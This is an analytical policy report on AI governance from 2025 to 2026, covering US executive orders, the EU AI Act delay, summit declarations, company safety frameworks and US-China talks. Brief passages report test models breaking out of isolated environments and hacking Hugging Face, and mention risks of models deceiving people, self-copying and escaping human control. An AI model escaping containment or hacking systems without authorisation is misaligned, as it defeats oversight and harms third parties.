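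According to Insurance Journal (2025), states that regulated AI would only have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure under the Senate version, which would not have banned their laws outright. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the wording also put a $42 billion broadband programme at risk. The committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which gives her account, counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

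Early on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee (Vote No. 363; Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2025). Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against the amendment.

This margin overstates senators' opposition to the idea. All 100 senators voted, so Ted Cruz, who had been trying to save the moratorium that night, must have voted to remove it. He had negotiated a compromise with Blackburn, and WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports his claim that it could have "passed easily" if she had not backed out. He also said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Cruz had an interest in making these claims, but once the compromise collapsed, supporters of the moratorium gained nothing by voting for a measure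 that was going to fail. The vote does not show how many senators would accept a narrower limit on state laws.

Five months after the Senate refused to withhold broadband money from states over their AI laws, Trump tried to do so without a vote. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose some of their remaining money from the broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed.

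The order also required White House advisers to draft a law that would override state rules, except those on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. Trump's officials sent Congress a proposal in March 2026, but it had not passed by June, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). The lawsuits moved faster than the proposal. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the order had singled out.

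### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models early (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Agencies had until August 1 to design the scheme.

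King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, like much of the news coverage, says the government can get a model up to 30 days before its public release. But under the order, trusted partners also get the model early, so the government could see it more than 30 days before the public does.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
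| **Models covered** | Set by computing power used in training, until Commerce chose other criteria | Chosen by the NSA director after classified tests |
| **Dangers named** | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| **What developers do** | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government access to the model |
| **Who can end it** | Any president | Any president, and any developer can decline to take part |

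Trump's order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because it seeks access to the model itself. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents the order as a major change. But CAISI was already testing models before release, so the order partly expanded an existing practice and gave the security agencies control of it. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The White House denied that it was overseeing models.

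Collin Hogue-Spears, an executive at the software security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that voluntary testing was "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He sees no obvious basis in existing security laws for forcing developers to submit their models. Biden had compelled developers to report information, and ten days after Trump signed the June order, his administration barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Neither measure forced a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so Hogue-Spears may be right about compulsory submission. But a government that can restrict a model's use can pressure developers who decline to submit it voluntarily.

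### Why the administration turned to testing

The order itself is the best evidence that new cyber capabilities caused the change, because it deals with almost nothing else. It tells agencies to strengthen their defences, sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws and asks prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted hacking. Eight weeks before Trump signed it, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that excels at finding such flaws. The blog post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) traces the order to that announcement. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) also names new models as the catalyst. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explained the order to members by describing models that can find unknown flaws and exploit them with little human help.

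Public opinion is a less likely cause, because overall concern about AI had barely changed since 2023. Opinion of data centres had changed a great deal, but the order doesn't address them.

Personal relations affected the timing and some of the details. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 and had invited AI executives to the ceremony (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He called it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after phone calls from technology leaders and from Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

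The order's text changed little before it was signed, although Mitchell describes the May version as broader. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed order nearly identical to a leaked draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable differences. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and the security agencies must also consult the Commerce Secretary. The callers may have won a shorter review, but they did not stop the policy. Good relations with Anthropic cannot explain the policy either, since the Pentagon was fighting the company in court at the time.

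If cyber capabilities were the main reason for the administration's interest in testing, that interest should last as long as new models keep finding dangerous flaws, but it would not necessarily extend to other risks.

### A proposed ban and a voluntary accord

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The tests in the June order measure how well a model can hack, but these incidents drew attention to the separate risk of models hacking without authorisation.

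ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in early September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a much stricter bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

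According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of the definition is so broad that it might cover models already on sale, as the magazine Reason argued in November.

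A statute would last longer than an executive order, because a future president could not cancel it alone, but it is much harder to pass. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in a Congress that had struggled to agree on milder rules. Even if Congress passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Reason reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That ban would affect less of the industry and might attract more votes, but its supporters would still have to define which uses of AI in research it covers.

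Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that people in both industry and government were calling for a pause. Trump refused to slow development (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, 2026). On September 29 the White House unveiled another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke in favour of working with the companies instead of regulating them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI promised internal checks, outside audits and reviews by their boards. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

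In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Clayton said the group had 120 days to report on AI's risks and recommend what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton would have or whether he would review advanced models, as MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports.

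On December 3, officials met the companies to set dates for carrying out the accord. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Biden's order had required developers to report their test results to the government. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, and missing a deadline does not break any law.

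## The European Union's AI Act after its adoption

The European Union (EU) passed the AI Act as a law, so no European leader could end it with a signature, as Trump ended Biden's AI order. Changing the Act takes another law, which the European Commission proposes and which both the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote, must approve. In the summer of 2026, they approved a law that postponed the Act's most demanding rules. It took effect six days before companies would have had to start obeying those rules.

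### Bans first, high-risk systems last

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists the banned practices, which include social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Other uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or helping decide who can get a loan, are "high-risk" but legal under conditions. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it.

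The AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers must document each model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The bans started on February 2, 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models on August 2, 2025. Most other rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring. The rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, were due to apply on August 2, 2027.

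The high-risk rules needed the most preparation. Standards bodies had to write technical standards that show companies how to comply, and governments had to set up authorities to supervise them. The long wait gave companies time to prepare, but also gave opponents time to change the rules before anyone was used to following them.

### Pressure to delay

The Commission's priorities had begun to change by the time the bans took effect. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a summit in Paris, "We want Europe to be one of the leading AI continents." She also said AI needed people's confidence, according to Verian's *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, so she was not renouncing regulation. But the Commission increasingly spoke of simplifying rules and protecting Europe's competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, connects this language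 with Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had warned in a report on competitiveness that regulation was holding back European technology companies.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a delay itself. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions lobbying by American and European firms, and says that the US government had raised concerns about cross-border innovation and AI training. The article relies on unnamed media reports, so it is weak evidence of how much American pressure mattered. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that member governments also doubted that companies and regulators would be ready in time.

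Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules" but about having standards and guidelines ready first. The preamble to the law that followed, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives a similar reason, that the standards and the national authorities were not ready on time.

Late standards probably did make a delay necessary. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, was sceptical of the new law but thought a delay was inevitable because hardly anyone could have met the August 2026 date. However, the new law also relaxed a duty to train staff and moved some machinery out of the Act's main rules. The new concern with competitiveness explains these changes better than late standards do.

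Governments were also responsible for some of the delay. They were supposed to set up the national authorities, and when many of these were not ready, the governments voted to postpone the rules.

### What the new law changed

The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on November 19, 2025. An omnibus is a law that makes many separate changes at once. The European Parliament reached a deal with the member governments in May 2026, and on June 16 it adopted a position that replaced its amendments from March (European Parliament, 2026). Members approved the position by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on June 29, and the law took effect on July 27.

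| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| **Eight banned practices** | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| **Duties for general-purpose models** | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| **High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit** | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| **High-risk AI in regulated products** | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| **Marking AI-generated content** | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; December 2, 2026, for those already on the market |
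| **Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material** | – | December 2, 2026 |

The EU delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for products. It did not delay the duties that matter most to AI developers, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models still began on August 2, 2026.

The delay could permanently exempt some high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk rules don't cover systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless the provider later changes the design significantly. According to the preamble, this exemption applies to a whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards.

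If a company first sold a program for sorting job applications in October 2026, the program would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the start under the old timetable. Now the company can keep selling it after December 2027 without ever meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The 2024 Act already had this exemption, but the delay extends it to systems first sold during another 16 months. Its importance depends on how often companies redesign their products and on what regulators count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

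Several duties became lighter. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they must "take measures to support" that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level. Smaller firms can file simpler documentation. The definition of "safety component" is also narrower, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count as high-risk unless its failure would endanger people or property.

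AI in machinery now comes under the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law, to apply by August 2, 2028. If it does so on time, manufacturers will follow one set of rules instead of two, and protection should be about the same. If it is late, machines could go without AI requirements for longer.

Parliament and the governments also reversed some of the Commission's proposals. Under the Act, a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even if it belongs to a category that normally is. The Commission proposed that these providers no longer have to register their systems in a public database. Without registration, regulators would struggle to find providers that had wrongly exempted themselves. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that negotiators restored the requirement, along with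 a stricter limit on using sensitive personal data to look for bias. The final law shortened the registration form and gave existing systems four extra months, rather than the six first proposed, to start marking AI-generated content.

Enforcement became stronger in one respect, because the Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within the largest online platforms. The office can inspect company premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. It can also penalise a company for each day it delays cooperating, by up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The preamble says the Commission should give the office enough money and permanent technical staff, but it doesn't set a number.

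### Did the public change its mind?

Eurobarometer, the Commission's survey series, interviews about 26,000 people across all 27 member states, mostly face to face. Its questions about controlling AI have changed over the years:

| Interviews | Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Robots and AI need careful management | 88% |
| April–May 2024 | The same | 84% |
| February–March 2025 | It is important that public authorities shape AI to respect our rights and values | 83% |
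| 2026 | AI should be carefully regulated for safety, even if this constrains developers | 80% |

The apparent slow decline in these figures doesn't show a thermostatic response, in which people want less regulation once they have some. Only the first two figures come from the same question, and the 4-point fall between them happened before the AI Act was law. That fall, reported in Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The 2026 question included a cost of regulation, which the earlier ones did not, so it could easily have drawn less agreement even if public opinion hadn't changed.

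Europeans became less positive about the latest digital technologies in the years before the Act. Between 2017 and 2024, the share who thought them good for the economy fell by 13 points to 62%, and the share who thought them good for society fell by 8 points to 56%.

The Commission could also point to public support for competitiveness. In Eurobarometer's *The Digital Decade 2025* (2025), 85% thought it important for authorities to help European companies compete globally, about the same as the 83% who wanted them to shape AI. Respondents could call every item important, so the survey does not show what they would give up. The 2026 survey came closer to measuring that trade-off. Only 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible if this meant some risk to safety, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026).

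The Commission both funds these surveys and regulates AI, and few people would say they oppose "careful" regulation. But Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a nine-country survey from outside the Commission that also found people wanted rules, though not bans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. Many people evidently want governments to control AI even though they haven't yet made up their minds about it.

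Leaders therefore changed direction without any visible change in what the public wanted. They had the 2026 result in time, because the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) reported the 80% figure before the full survey came out in June. This doesn't show that they defied the public, since none of these surveys asked about a delay. Someone who wants careful regulation might prefer to wait 16 months for rules that companies can follow, while others might see the delay as a favour to the companies.

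It is unclear whether the delay reduced trust in the EU. In early 2025, Eurobarometer found that 44% of Europeans thought the EU protected their rights online well, 1 point fewer than a year before, but the question covers much more than AI. Pew's 2025 survey found that more people trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China to do so. Both surveys took place months before the Commission proposed the delay.

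The public pays little attention to the Act, which is probably why leaders could change direction when public opinion had not changed. Few voters know the Act's timetable, while companies and national officials follow it closely.

### A weaker law or a more workable one

Campaigners thought the delay proved that companies could defeat a law without getting it repealed. People vs Big Tech, Greenpeace International and other groups protested outside the Commission the day after Parliament's vote. Ava Lee, who runs People vs Big Tech, argued that the EU could not claim digital sovereignty while tearing up "its legal foundations". Much of the evidence supports her. The rules on hiring and credit will start 40 months after the Act entered into force instead of 24, and some systems may never have to meet them. Governments have also shown that a deadline can be postponed if they don't prepare for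 it.

The Commission replied that the new law set a clear timetable and strengthened protection by banning "nudification" apps. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, takes a similar view in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, saying the law keeps the Act's basic approach and mainly changes deadlines. Good evidence supports the Commission's view too. The original bans and the duties for general-purpose models survived a change in politics that might have ended them, and legislators added a ban while easing other rules. Changing the law took eight months of negotiation, which gave Parliament and the governments the chance to restore the registration duty.

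Some critics think the EU changed too little. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU gained time but did not fix the problem. If she is right, the same complaints will return as the new deadline approaches.

The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have lasted well, at least on paper. Its main protections for people whose job or loan applications are assessed by algorithms have never applied, so it is too early to call them durable. The preamble to the new law postponing them says the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays". If the standards and guidance are late again in 2027, the argument for another postponement will be as strong as it was in 2025.

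## Summit declarations, company pledges and the US-China talks

The EU can fine companies that break the AI Act once its deadlines arrive, but most international promises on AI have no penalty behind them. They last only as long as the people who made them, or their successors, want to keep them. Since 2023, governments have issued declarations at four AI summits, twenty companies have pledged to keep the dangers of their models within limits, and the American and Chinese presidents have discussed guardrails.

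### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people misused them or lost control of them. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the declaration and promised to study these risks together, develop policies to deal with them and meet again. They set no deadline for the policies and accepted that countries' approaches might differ.

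In Seoul six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the Australian government published with the summit's other texts, shows that they named two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to propose thresholds for such risks before the next summit, in France. China, one of the two leading AI powers, did not sign the ministers' text, which was the most detailed of the summit texts on safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, says China left open the possibility of taking part later.

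| Summit | Signatories | US | UK | China | Place of safety in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Main subject |
| **Seoul, May 2024 (ministers)** | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | One of three priorities, with named risks |
| **Paris, February 2025** | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | No | Yes | One aim among many |
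| **New Delhi, February 2026** | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear |

The Paris statement contained no thresholds. It called for AI that was safe, trustworthy and sustainable "for people and the planet", and for wider access to the technology. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to tell what in the text Britain disagreed with. The government denied that it was following the Trump administration, and it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

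The United States gave no formal reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette. But Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and that policies for growth should come before safety. If both governments meant what they said, Britain thought the text too weak on security, while the United States disliked the idea of such rules. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, also concludes that the two had very different reasons.

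A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although its position had not changed. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also welcomed the summits' move away from safety but feared it was mostly cosmetic.

He could sign because the declaration committed him to almost nothing. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It covers skills, science, energy and access to computing, and its security section favours "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The declaration had 88 endorsers on February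 21 and 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

The decline of safety in the summit declarations had causes other than Donald Trump's return to office. His government refused to sign the Paris text, which had already moved to other subjects. France, as host, wanted investment in its AI industry, and India, the first developing country to hold a summit, wanted poorer countries to get more of the benefits of AI. A text that about ninety governments can accept also tends to demand less than one written for thirty.

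Public opinion does not explain the change either, at least in the United States, where overall concern about AI was the same in 2026 as in 2023. Safety may get more attention at the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that one of the summit's two priorities is the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI".

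### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made more specific promises in Seoul than governments did. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks from its models and what it would do about them. The framework had to include thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, says the thresholds were due before the French summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

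The promise to publish is the easiest to check. By May 2025, three months after the deadline, 12 companies had published a framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the 20 signatories still had not, including all three Chinese companies (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai). So 60% of the signatories had published a framework, and few if any of them seem to have done so after May.

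The deadline probably helped get frameworks published. More than half of them date from 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Twelve companies had published by May, so many of those frameworks must have appeared within a few months of the Paris meeting. Some companies might have published anyway, but the timing is what one would expect if the pledge had hurried them.

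The safety frameworks that companies published were often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

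Most of the team that produced these scores worked at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter risk management, and the team based its criteria on an earlier proposal by one of its own members. It scored what the companies' documents promised, which may be more or less than what the companies do. A low score does not by itself mean that a company broke its Seoul pledge.

Every company, though, scored less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, which is close to what the companies had pledged to do. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe", with no measurable test. Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and several judged their risks partly by what competitors were doing. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise like that. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* says that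 outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks at all. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission outside reviews of whether they followed theirs.

Legislators have since given the frameworks some legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The law makes existing promises more expensive to break, but it may also encourage companies to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

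### How Anthropic changed its framework

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments without clear justification, and they argue that outsiders need a record of changes to tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the oldest frameworks and has gone through several versions.

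The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It also promised to define the fourth level before it trained a model that reached the third, so that it would not be writing the rules for a model it already had.

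The second version, from October 2024, dropped that promise about the fourth level. It also allowed six months of further work on a model between full rounds of testing, up from three. Anthropic said it had learned from a year's experience that it needed more flexibility. It admitted to some minor failures under the old rules, including finishing a set of tests three days late.

Anthropic kept one of its more expensive promises in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. But about a week earlier, it had made the security standard for that level somewhat easier to meet by dropping the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

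The largest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came with the third version in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and that governments had not passed rules requiring all developers to pause together. In place of the promise, it committed to regular public reports on the risks of its models. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

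The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, keeping the promise had come closer to requiring a sacrifice. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which made no exception for companies whose rivals continue development. Since each company sets its own thresholds, Anthropic could still technically comply by setting them high enough. Anthropic had the best-scoring framework in 2025 and dropped its strongest commitment within months.

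AI companies seem to keep the easier promises best. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had done the most to mark AI-generated content and the least to protect their models' weights from theft.

### Chinese officials and AI risk

The Chinese government's interest in extreme risks from AI has grown for several years, though its wording has mostly stayed the same. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces this interest to leading scientists around 2020. In 2021 Wen Gao, who runs a large AI laboratory and has briefed the Communist Party's top leaders, co-wrote a paper arguing that if AI improved itself until it far surpassed people, the result would be catastrophic without precautions.

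That September, an expert committee at China's science ministry called for people to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The committee had little authority, and the first Chinese rules on AI, which followed within about a year, were mainly about controlling online content. After ChatGPT appeared, more senior scientists spoke publicly about the dangers, including Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping used nearly the same phrase about human control in a set of principles for international AI governance, and weeks later a Chinese vice minister attended the Bletchley summit.

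Sheehan did not treat this as proof of concern, because Beijing also wanted to avoid being left out of international rule-making. He gave more weight to a July 2024 document in which the party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The document covers domestic economic and social policy, so it was less obviously meant to please foreigners. It put AI in a passage about dangers such as unsafe food, disasters and disease, and covered AI-generated content separately.

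Translation adds some doubt about what Chinese pledges mean, because the word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". A promise of safe AI can mean keeping models under control, keeping hackers out or maintaining political stability. Chinese officials also often say that failing to develop is the greatest threat to *anquan*. On that view, catching up with the United States is part of staying safe.

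In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned in much plainer language that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to retirement, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. An idea that began with a few scientists had reached the party's journal in about six years, but neither the essay nor the plan yet obliges Chinese developers to do anything.

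### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel is the easiest part of the arrangement to judge later, by whether officials use it when a serious incident occurs.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and their governments described the talks differently. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", which he did not describe. The Chinese government said the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used that phrase in 2023, and the science ministry's committee had used it in 2021, so China made no new commitment by repeating it.

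Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its published summary of the meeting.

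Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. Leaders often agree on things before their officials write them down, and an informal understanding can still affect how armies behave. But without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the agreement, or even that both understood it the same way. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person switched the system on. A new American president could also deny that the agreement existed.

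A spoken agreement also leaves the United States the freedom that the Pentagon insisted on in its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude in a certain way, but it would not rule out that use in a contract.

### Would the public support a treaty?

Most Americans say they would support a much stronger promise than any their leaders have made. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults that the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran in July and August 2025. The program first briefed respondents and gave them arguments on both sides, which experts from each side had reviewed. Afterward, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in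 March 2024.

The arguments against a treaty were not feeble. Between 60% and 64% of people found them convincing, including the argument that a ban could give the advantage to enemies who ignored it. The arguments in favour convinced 74% to 81%. If 64% found an opposing argument convincing and 74% still wanted the treaty, the two groups must overlap by at least:

64 + 74 − 100 = 38%

More than a third of Americans accepted that a treaty had a serious drawback and supported it anyway. This is much better evidence of firm support than an ordinary poll can give. But the published results do not include the level of support before people were given the arguments, so they cannot show how many changed their minds.

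Measured support for the treaty fell by 7 points in about 17 months. If the 2024 survey had the same 3-point margin of error as the later one, a fall of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. This calculation is rough because the program recruited people from panels that anyone can join. But support for the five domestic AI rules in the same surveys changed by 4 points or less, so the fall in support for the treaty was probably real. Party leaders are not an obvious cause, since 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats still favoured the treaty.

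A real campaign over a treaty would test support more severely than this survey did. People would probably hear one side more than the other, and they would know who was speaking. The respondents read that a ban might help America's enemies, but they did not hear it from a president they had voted for. If Trump campaigned against a treaty, Republican support could fall a long way, as Republican sympathy for Anthropic probably did after he attacked the company.

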